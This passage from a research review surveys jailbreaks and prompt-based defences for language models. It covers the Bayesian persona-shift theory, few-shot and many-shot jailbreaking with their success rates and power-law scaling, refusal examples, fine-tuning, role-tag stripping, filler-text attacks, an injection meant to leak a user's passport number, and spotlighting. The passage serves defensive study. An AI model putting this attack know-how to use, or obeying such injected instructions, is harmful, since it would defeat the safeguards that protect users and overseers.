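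Nardo goes further and conjectures that a chatbot will turn into its bad character if a conversation lasts long enough. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* doubted that this would hold for an idealised Bayesian predictor, and the mathematics supports that doubt. When a mixture generates its own text, the average weight of each component stays constant, because rare large shifts towards the bad character balance frequent small shifts away from it. An attacker can upset this balance by supplying a line that the bad character would say.

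A hostile line is strong evidence only if the well-behaved component would rarely produce a text containing it. If that component also produces conversations in which a user attacks and the assistant refuses, the attack does little to distinguish the components. Training on attacks paired with refusals could therefore weaken the evidence from each hostile sentence, as well as lower α. But ordinary alignment training may strengthen that evidence. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would shorten the attack that their theorem guarantees.

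A token's position in a passage also matters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a test in which a model processed text written in character for three roles, once with the matching role prompt and once with a generic assistant prompt. The researchers recorded the model's surprise at each token, which is higher the less probable the model considered it. With the generic prompt, the opening tokens were much more surprising, but average surprise fell towards the level seen with the matching prompt over the next several dozen tokens. The researchers interpret this as the model updating from the Assistant to the role. If they are right, the start of a passage carries most of the evidence, and later sentences in the same vein add less. Long preambles and repetitive attacks would then have diminishing returns, while a short attack that changes the character would benefit from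 its informative opening.

Wolf and colleagues' argument still works with some weakening of this kind. The evidence per sentence can shrink in proportion to 1/n^η, where n is the number of sentences so far and η is less than 1, because the total still grows without limit. If the total levelled off, a model with a small enough α could resist text of any length from that source.

### Later work on Bayesian scaling laws

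*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to predict how a model's behaviour changes as its prompt fills with examples. Its formula, like the one in the worked example, starts from prior odds and multiplies them by a constant factor for each example in the prompt. The researchers fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but the model still behaved unsafely when the prompt contained enough examples of it. This matches theorem 1's prediction for training that lowers α without removing the component.

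The fit is only modest evidence that models reason in a Bayesian way. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a simple power law. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners. In small models trained on synthetic data, their formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Preference training also changed what these small models had learned about each pattern, so it can do more than alter the prior.

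Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, drop the assumption that every example counts equally. Their formula for the log odds after N examples is b + kNᵖ, where b is the starting value, k sets the strength of the evidence and p is less than 1. The formula incorporates the power law that earlier researchers had measured for many-shot jailbreaking. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions as a psychopath would, for instance. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. They also shifted b directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, and the formula predicted how many examples would then make the persona more likely than not.

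The break-even number is now (−b/k)^(1/p), so a low starting value helps the defender more. With b at −6, k at 1 and p at one half, the attacker needs 36 examples instead of the 6 in the worked example. Lowering b to −9 raises the number to 81. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether defensive text can lower b like this. Their formula also covers only examples of one kind, so it doesn't predict how much evidence an attacker could fit into a short input by searching for the best wording.

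## Refusal examples placed in the prompt

Bigelow and colleagues counted how many examples of bad behaviour it takes to change a model. A developer can also use examples to defend a model, by starting every conversation with a few harmful requests that the assistant has declined. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this defence and the corresponding attack, in which the examples show the assistant complying. The examples don't need to be about the same subject as the real request.

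### A few examples in each direction

For the attack, Wei and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500, and used an automated jailbreak to get answers to them from Vicuna, a small open model. They placed up to 20 of these exchanges before each test request. They checked whether each attack had succeeded with a search for refusal phrases and a judge model, and settled disagreements by hand. The table gives success rates in percent. A dash means the examples didn't fit in the context window, which held 4,096 tokens in the three open models.

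| Harmful examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

The defence used only one or two refusals, obtained by sending Vicuna plain harmful requests. It was compared with a reminder in the system prompt to give only safe answers. The next table averages success rates over the three open models, again in percent. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request over 20 rounds, and AutoDAN evolves a passage of text to put before the request.

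| Attack | No defence | Written reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, string found on other models | 39 | 28 | 11 | 8 |
| PAIR | 43 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| GCG, optimised against the defence | 65 | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| AutoDAN, optimised against the defence | 67 | 64 | 56 | 44 |

Even one refusal example worked better than the reminder in every row of the table. Two examples stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the adversarial string came from other models, but only about two fifths when GCG could optimise the string against the defence. These adaptive attacks ran for only 100 optimisation steps, so a longer attack might do better.

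Wei and colleagues also put refusal examples and harmful examples in one prompt for Vicuna, with the developer's refusals first. Two refusals lowered the success rate of an attack with ten harmful examples from 87% to 56%. An attack with five harmful examples and no refusals succeeded 45% of the time, so the two refusals offset fewer than five harmful examples.

The refusal examples barely changed the models' scores on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks and added at most 2% to the running time. These benchmarks wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

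### Why so few examples could matter

Wei and colleagues explain these results with the same kind of mixture as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, but count whole examples instead of sentences. The harmful component has weight λ and the safe component 1 − λ. Each example answer is more than e^Δ times as likely under the component it illustrates as under the other. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful component's, it is enough to show

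k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

harmful examples. To bring it within ε of the safe component's, the developer needs the same number of refusals with ln(1/(1 − λ)) in place of ln(1/λ). Suppose λ is one in a million, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.01. The formula then gives ten examples for the attacker and three for the developer, because earlier safety training has made λ small.

This comparison is of limited use. With λ that small, the model is already well within ε of the safe component without any examples. Developers add refusals because users may wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, but the theorem doesn't account for jailbreaks. It assumes that both components are equally likely to produce any given request, so the wording of a request can't shift the odds between them. The formula therefore can't predict how many refusals it would take to stop a jailbreak.

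### Later tests against jailbreaks

Later results are mostly weaker. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that adding two refusal examples to the prompt was the weakest of the existing defences it tested, and that it sometimes made models more harmful.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added three example refusals to each of two short system prompts and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters against six known jailbreaks. One prompt gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and the other gave it the task of responding safely. They report that, on AdvBench, the refusals raised the share of safe responses by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by 8.7 with the task prompt. They conclude that examples reinforce a role but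 distract the model from a task.

However, the two averages cover different models. The first leaves out the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, whose share of safe responses fell from 90.8% to 77.6%, while the second includes it. Over all five models, the first average is −0.9 points. Wang and colleagues report averages of −0.9 and −4.0 points across their four test sets, with large differences between models. They also tried only one wording of each prompt, so the gap between the role and task prompts may come from the wording. The evidence that three refusals can make a defended model less safe is stronger than the evidence that a role prompt prevents this.

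Larger models gained little from the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten example refusals, then attacked them with conversations that approach a harmful request over several messages. The success rate fell from 89.3% to 88.0% against GPT-4o in one test, and from 88.9% to 86.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. Each message in such a conversation can look harmless on its own, which may be why examples of refusing blunt requests help so little. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones.

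### Examples of ignoring an injected instruction

The same idea can work against prompt injection if the examples show the assistant continuing its task. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in an appendix to *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to summarise 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. About 60% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, and a written warning hardly helped. Adding a few examples, one of which showed the assistant describing an injected instruction instead of obeying it, brought the rate below 5%. A second, slightly different set of examples did about as well.

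Hines and colleagues nevertheless distrusted the result and recommended spotlighting instead. Developers can write examples only of attacks they know about, and these may not protect fully against other attacks. The experimenters also used the same knowledge to write both the examples and the test. The injection in their sample prompt asks for a single word, just as the test attacks do, so the model may have learned to recognise that one trick. Wei and colleagues' experiments have a milder form of this problem, since their refusals and test requests both came from AdvBench.

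Testing against an adaptive attacker can show how much of the protection survives. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on published defences, concentrated on other prompt defences (spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and an optimised prompt). Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did test examples, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a description of prompt injection with some examples, then had it read a calendar entry containing an instruction to leak the user's passport number. Three automated methods searched for effective wordings of that instruction, first against the undefended model and then against the defended one. The table gives the percentage success rate of each method's best wording.

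| Search method | No defence | Examples, attack developed without them | Examples, attack developed against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 46.2 | 59.8 |
| Beam search | 98.6 | 34.4 | 66.6 |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 100 | 67.6 | 98.4 |

The refusal examples gave almost no protection against the strongest method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, once the attacker could adapt. In this method, a model proposes and refines candidate wordings. It found its best wording after fewer queries to the defended model (1,620) than to the undefended one (4,320).

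In an earlier test with static attacks, examples helped the larger model much more. They lowered the success rate of Actor-Critic attacks from 98.2% to 14.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 97.6% to 89.0% on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues suggest that a more capable model makes better use of examples. They didn't report an adaptive attack on the larger model, so its advantage might not hold against one.

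### Where the examples go

Shi and colleagues also varied the number and position of the examples on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using static Actor-Critic attacks. Some examples showed the assistant following an injected instruction, and others showed it responding correctly. One example of each kind in the system prompt lowered the attacks' success rate from 98.4% to 89.6%, while four of each lowered it only to 91.6%. A single example of a correct response, placed after the retrieved email, lowered it to 19.8%.

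When the defensive text came after the email, scores for summaries of harmless emails fell from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.20 on an automatic quality scale. They hardly changed when the text was in the system prompt. Each example also added 100 to 200 tokens.

A defense placed after the untrusted text may not need examples. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a plain warning in that position held the adaptive Tree of Attacks with Pruning to 10.8%. But the warning forbade the attacker's exact goal, revealing private information, and Shi and colleagues note that users sometimes want a model to share such information with someone they trust.

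Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect of position in jailbreaks. They tested one refusal on Llama 3.1 8B against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. The attack's success rate was 77.0% without a defence, 71.5% with the refusal at the start, 55.8% with it in the middle and 0% with it after the user's final request. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they found almost no loss of usefulness. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. They used only existing attacks, none designed to get round a refusal in that final position, so the 0% result may not hold against an attack that is.

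In the simple mixture theory, an example carries the same evidence wherever it appears, so the theory can't explain these differences. The differences fit better with the earlier finding that a safety prompt became less effective as padding separated it from the attack.

### Fetching examples that match the attack

If examples protect mainly against attacks that resemble them, a developer could keep a large collection and choose from it for each request. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the original defence, describe such a system in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. They began with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that persuades the model to answer everything and only add a warning to dangerous content. It succeeded 53.4% of the time on average against three small open models. Fixed refusal examples lowered this to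 40.6%, and examples of refusing a different jailbreak lowered it to 42.5%.

Safety Context Retrieval starts with a store of 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone identifies a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests, generates refusals and adds the pairs to the store. For every incoming prompt, harmful or not, a separate model converts the text into a vector and finds the four stored requests with the most similar vectors. The system then inserts those requests and their refusals before the user's prompt.

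Chen, Wei and colleagues simulated three new jailbreaks and added 100 examples of each to the store. One translates the request into Marathi, and another, ReNeLLM, hides it in a task such as completing a piece of code. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
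| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

The prompt needed only a few examples. Two retrieved refusals lowered the average attack success rate across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM from 55.9% to 18.5%, and four lowered it to 16.2%.

The store also worked with few examples of a new attack. The researchers varied its size from 500 to 50,000 entries and checked whether the four retrieved examples belonged to the same attack as the incoming prompt. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, accuracy came close to 100% once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack, even when these were a tiny fraction of its entries. Accuracy was lower for translation, which the researchers attribute to other multilingual prompts already in the store.

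These jailbreaks are easy to find because they reuse the same wrapping text. In the paper's illustration for ReNeLLM, the incoming prompt and the retrieved examples open with the same sentences. An attacker who rewrote the wrapper could make the search return less relevant refusals, but Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't test an attack on the retrieval step. They acknowledge that the system may struggle with attacks unlike anything in its store.

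On harmless tasks, average scores rose from 64.4% to 68.0% in coding, fell from 70.3% to 69.1% in mathematics, and stayed at 63.3% on a general knowledge test. Individual models varied more, with Llama 3.1 losing about four points in coding and Qwen gaining almost twelve. None of these tests contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. Over-refusal is most likely on such questions, because the search would put refusals of similar-sounding harmful requests directly before them. The knowledge test also took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9, and the retrieval model nearly doubled the memory required.

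Retrieval lets developers defend against a newly discovered attack sooner, because adding examples is quicker than retraining the model. But someone still has to notice the attack first. Until then, the only examples available are refusals written for other attacks, and with examples like these, Skeleton Key still succeeded about 40% of the time. An attacker who uses an automated search can also produce new wording for each target, so the developer may have no earlier report to collect examples from.

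## Many-shot jailbreaking and the prompt defences tried against it

Wei and colleagues' attack used at most 20 harmful examples. Many-shot jailbreaking is the same attack with dozens or hundreds of examples. It became practical between early 2023 and early 2024, as the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) generated their examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the questions and answers, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the request they wanted answered at the end. They gave the target model the whole conversation as a single input. The basic attack needed API access because chat products such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented assistant replies.

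Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies to four kinds of request. Claude 2.0 also classified the replies, and its labels matched the hand labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases.

| Harmful examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
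| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. A developer who tested the model with only eight examples would have seen a rate of about 1% or less and could easily have concluded that the attack didn't work.

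Some behaviours were easier to bring about. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256, the largest number tested. In another test, the examples were yes-or-no questions answered as a psychopath would answer them. After about 128 examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly always answered that way too.

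Some of the researchers repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests. The best earlier method in HarmBench's published results for that model was PAIR, which succeeded on 2%. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

An attacker might not have examples of the exact behaviour they want. For requests about deception, Anil and colleagues found that examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone didn't work. Variety therefore seemed to matter more than a close match, although in most of the other categories mismatched examples made the attack less effective.

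### A power law in the number of examples

Success rates reveal little while they are close to zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to particular harmful replies. They fitted the average negative log-probability to

−log P = C n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples. A lower value means a more probable harmful reply. C determines how improbable the reply is when there are few examples, α determines how quickly further examples make it more probable, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with a slope of −α and a height set by C.

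Wolf and colleagues' theorem uses α differently, for the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model receives any input. Lowering that weight makes bad behaviour less likely at the start, so it is closer to raising C.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack counts as successful once −log P falls to 0.7, which is a probability of about 50%. Solving the formula for n gives

n = (C / (0.7 − K))^(1/α)

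as long as K is below 0.7. The table starts from a model with C at 7, α at 0.5 and K at zero, and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Chance of the harmful reply after one example | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,100 | 100 |
| C doubled to 14 | 1 in 1.2 million | 400 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 1 in 1,100 | 10,000 |
| α lowered to 0 | 1 in 1,100 | No number is enough |
| K raised to 1 | 1 in 3,000 | No number is enough |

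Doubling C makes the model look about a thousand times safer after one example, but the attacker needs only four times as many examples to overcome it. Halving α makes no difference after one example, but the attacker then needs 100 times as many. Tests with short prompts can therefore make the weaker improvement look better.

The longest prompts against Claude 2.0 averaged about 340 tokens per example. At that length, 400 examples would take up 136,000 tokens and fit easily in a million-token window, while 10,000 would take up 3.4 million tokens, too many to fit. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher C can still be enough to protect a model with a small window. But they also found that adding another jailbreak to each example could lower C, which would undo some of that protection.

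The 50% threshold suits one-word answers best because the formula describes the probability of one exact text, and any particular wording of a long answer is improbable. For the harmful requests in the first table, −log P stayed in the hundreds even as the attack began to succeed. The curve shows how quickly harmful answers become more likely, but separate tests are needed to find out when the model starts giving them.

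Anil and colleagues found similar curves for harmless tasks, including trivia and logic puzzles. They took this as evidence that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples, which would make it hard to block without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

A simplified model in the paper's appendix suggests where a power law could come from. In it, one part of the network averages a summary of each example. With n random examples, this average typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the average effect on the probability of success is proportional to 1/n. This would make α equal to 1 for every language model, so the simplified model can't explain why α varied with size.

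### Refusals and warnings against 205 examples

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that only change the prompt. For the first, they used Wei and colleagues' method, placing 20 refusals by Claude 2.0 before the attack. For the second, the Cautionary Warning Defense, they put a paragraph before the attack warning that the question might be a trick, though it might also be harmless, and that the model should reflect before answering and was free to refuse. They also added a one-sentence reminder after the final request.

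With 205 harmful examples and no defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. The refusals lowered this to 54% and the warnings to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. The paper's main text says these requests were all about deception, but its appendix says they came from every category. The appendix is probably right, because the four categories in the table above average 59% at 205 examples.

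That table also shows roughly how much the refusals helped. Without a defence, the average success rate rises from 46% at 128 examples to 59% at 205, so a drop of seven percentage points is like cutting the attack from 205 examples to about 160. Each refusal therefore offset roughly two harmful examples. This is close to the result of Wei and colleagues' much smaller test, in which two refusals offset fewer than five harmful examples.

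At that rate, a developer would need about 100 refusals to cancel 205 harmful examples, and would have to include them in every prompt because the length of the next attack is unknown. The attacker could then add more examples. Anil and colleagues considered a defence impractical if it must grow with the attack.

The two defences also differed in position, so the results don't show that instructions work better than examples. All the refusals came before the harmful examples, while part of the warning came after them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried their single refusal against many-shot jailbreaking. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

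| Defence | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Ten refusals, Wei and colleagues' method | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| One refusal among the harmful examples | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| One refusal after the final request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

Ten refusals at the start did little better than one, but moving a single refusal to the end stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Much of the warning's success may therefore also come from the words just before the reply. Checking this would require testing each half of the warning separately, which Anil and colleagues didn't report doing.

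The exact rates in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' table are less certain than the effect of position. The table is labelled as a test with 32 harmful examples, but according to the text, Llama's rate peaks at 63.5% with 64 examples.

Anil and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to either defence, so the 2% rate doesn't measure how well the warnings would work against an attacker who knew about them. They also left the warnings' effect on ordinary use to later work.

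### Fine-tuning against the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during Anthropic's usual safety fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights through further training. This included imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for replies that a separate model prefers. Both methods raised C, so harmful replies became less likely when the prompt contained a few examples, but neither lowered α.

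The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and always ended with a good reply. In tests with up to 30 examples, this training had again raised C but hardly changed α. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten examples had the same result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the research, says that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

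The researchers also measured the effect of examples showing good behaviour. A model can learn from these in the same way as from bad ones, but after enough imitation training, adding more of them no longer made a good reply more likely, because the model had already learned to answer that way. Harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely.

This gives the attacker an advantage and may help explain why 20 refusals had so little effect. But the prompts in this test contained only good examples. A refusal could still be informative after a hundred harmful replies have made the model more likely to comply.

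Arora and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained small models on several artificial patterns and then fine-tuned them on just one. The largest of these models needed the most fine-tuning before they stopped picking up the other patterns from examples. None of the models had more than 114 million parameters, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens in commercial models.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about fine-tuning. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. The pair trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely. They included ordinary conversations and number sequences so the model could still hold a conversation and learn from harmless examples.

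They combined this with stripping role tags, the markers for user and assistant text. A company hosting a model can delete these tags from a user's text, but an attacker can use other labels instead. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this with randomly chosen labels, which also appeared in half of the attacks in their training data.

The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks. These had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. The columns for the first set of harmful requests and for insults use new cases from the same sources as the training data.

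| Defence | Harmful, set 1 | Harmful, set 2 | Harmful, set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71 | 79 | 4 |
| Role tags stripped | 99 | 100 | 100 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Both | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning also weakened the effect of additional examples. On three of the sets, they no longer made the harmful reply more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, the likelihood still rose with more examples, but more slowly than before.

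Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to the attacks with invented labels in their training data. Without these, they say, the model's resistance didn't extend beyond the kinds of attack it had trained on. Length may also explain the difference, because their training attacks had between 8 and 65 examples, so the 48-example test fell within the range seen in training. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. The newer result shows that fine-tuning can flatten the slope over the lengths used in training, but not that the slope stays flat beyond them.

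Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks from the first set would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Other researchers have run the Llama 3.1 models with a 128,000-token window, so an attack of that length would fit, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not test one.

Stripping role tags may also protect a small model better than a large one. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted the relabelled attacks partly because it couldn't follow the unfamiliar labels. Claude 2.0 handled such labels easily. When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the attack appeared to become more effective. They also tried unrelated labels, such as "banana" and "orange". Within a few turns, the model's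 internal activations represented these much like the real user and assistant tags.

The fine-tuning had few measurable drawbacks. Afterwards, the model refused fewer harmless requests, did equally well on a task it could learn only from examples, and scored 7.73 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, down from 7.85. But in long harmless conversations, judges comparing the two versions' replies preferred the original model's by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that more varied training conversations would fix this.

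They also tried to mark text as the user's or the assistant's by adding vectors to the model's activations. Each version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use.

### Attacks with harmless filler

If many-shot jailbreaking works by teaching a pattern, the content of the examples should matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of context. They selected 50 requests that models had refused when asked directly, then preceded them with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose, or meaningless "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

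Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. On Llama, meaningless text and a single harmless exchange repeated many times also matched or beat the harmful examples. The researchers then filled the 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the limit.

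With harmful examples, attack success was high at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The power law, by contrast, describes a curve that moves in only one direction. The difference could come partly from the measurements, because Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Anil and colleagues fitted the probability of particular replies.

A more important difference is that Kim and colleagues' main tests began with an instruction to take on a secret role, which was itself a jailbreak attempt. They chose it because it showed the rises and falls in attack success most clearly. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, although success still rose as length approached the maximum. The main results therefore show that filler can help another jailbreak work, but they are weaker evidence that filler is enough by itself.

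Pattern learning could still account for some of these results. In a long series of harmless questions with helpful answers, the assistant always complies, and the model may extend that pattern to a harmful request. The test with different numbers of examples doesn't rule this out. Arora and colleagues found that their synthetic models learned faster from longer examples, so 128 long examples might provide as much evidence as 2,048 short ones.

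Imitation is a weaker explanation for the effect of meaningless prose, which contains no assistant to imitate, so very long inputs probably weaken refusals for some other reason. But length can't be the whole explanation for the 2024 results. Length alone wouldn't make a model insult people who ask about guitars, and it wouldn't explain why examples of discrimination failed to work on requests about deception.

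Kim and colleagues didn't find that varied topics helped. They suggest this may be because they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples. If models have already learned to refuse requests like those in the public data, such examples could work poorly in an attack.

Safety training may also have changed which kind of filler works. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. Before instruction training, harmful examples made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones didn't, as the pattern theory predicts. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better but had become more vulnerable to harmless ones. The training may have taught it to recognise a series of harmful answers without making its refusals reliable in long contexts. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only one model.

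To look for the pattern inside the model, Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. With each increase, the activations moved further from those of harmful requests and closer to those of harmless ones. The researchers interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example acts like one small training step.

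Their mathematical argument holds only approximately and assumes each step is small. They also don't report the same measurement with harmless filler. If the activations drifted just as far after 16 harmless exchanges, the cause could be length or a general tendency to answer, rather than anything harmful in the examples.

### What developers did, and results on later models

Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it, and said in April 2024 that it had added mitigations to its own systems. It had more success with classifying and changing prompts before they reached the model than with fine-tuning, and gave as an example a fall in the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. It was still studying how these methods affected usefulness, including for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic also said that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but it wanted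 users to keep the benefits of long inputs.

According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported that its fine-tuning had improved Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot attacks. The experiments by Kim and colleagues support that claim for harmful examples but not for harmless filler.

Later commercial models have been much harder to attack this way than Claude 2.0 was. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, with no added defence, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gradual Crescendo attack succeeded 46% and 57% of the time against the same models, so an attacker would have had little reason to write out dozens of examples.

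Built-in filters may have contributed to these low rates by stopping some of the attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because such filters made it impossible to test the models directly.

When Chen, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of examples from 32 to 256, the attack's success rate still rose, to 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. With one refusal placed after the final request, the rate never exceeded 2.1% for Gemini or 2.5% for DeepSeek. All of these models predate 2026. In a million-token context window, 256 examples of the length used against Claude 2.0 would fill less than a tenth of the space.

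## Microsoft's spotlighting experiments

Marking untrusted text can help against prompt injections, though it is little use against many-shot jailbreaking. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in March 2024 to defend against injections. A program transforms the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains the transformation and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text.

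### Three ways to mark a sentence

Suppose an email contains the sentence "Lunch is at noon." The table shows what the model receives under each variant.

| Variant | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | `Lunch is at noon.` |
| Delimiting | `«Lunch is at noon.»` |
| Datamarking | `Lunch^is^at^noon.` |
| Encoding, with base64 | `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` |

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the whole document. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, here a caret. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which turns every three characters into four, so "Lun" becomes "THVu". The model must decode the text as it reads, which capable models can do without extra software.

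In a long document, an injected instruction may be thousands of words from the nearest delimiter. Datamarking puts a marker beside almost every word of the instruction, and encoding ensures that it never appears in plain English. Hines and colleagues wanted this kind of continuous signal to show where text came from. It might also avoid the problem of safety prompts weakening with distance from the attack, but they didn't report how their results varied with document length.

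### The 2024 results

The experiment used the 1,000 synthetic documents from the test of refusal examples, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the older text-davinci-003. An attack succeeded only if the keyword replaced the model's answer, so a summary that mentioned the document's instruction to print a word counted as a failed attack. A looser measure, which counted any reply affected by the injected text, showed the same trends.

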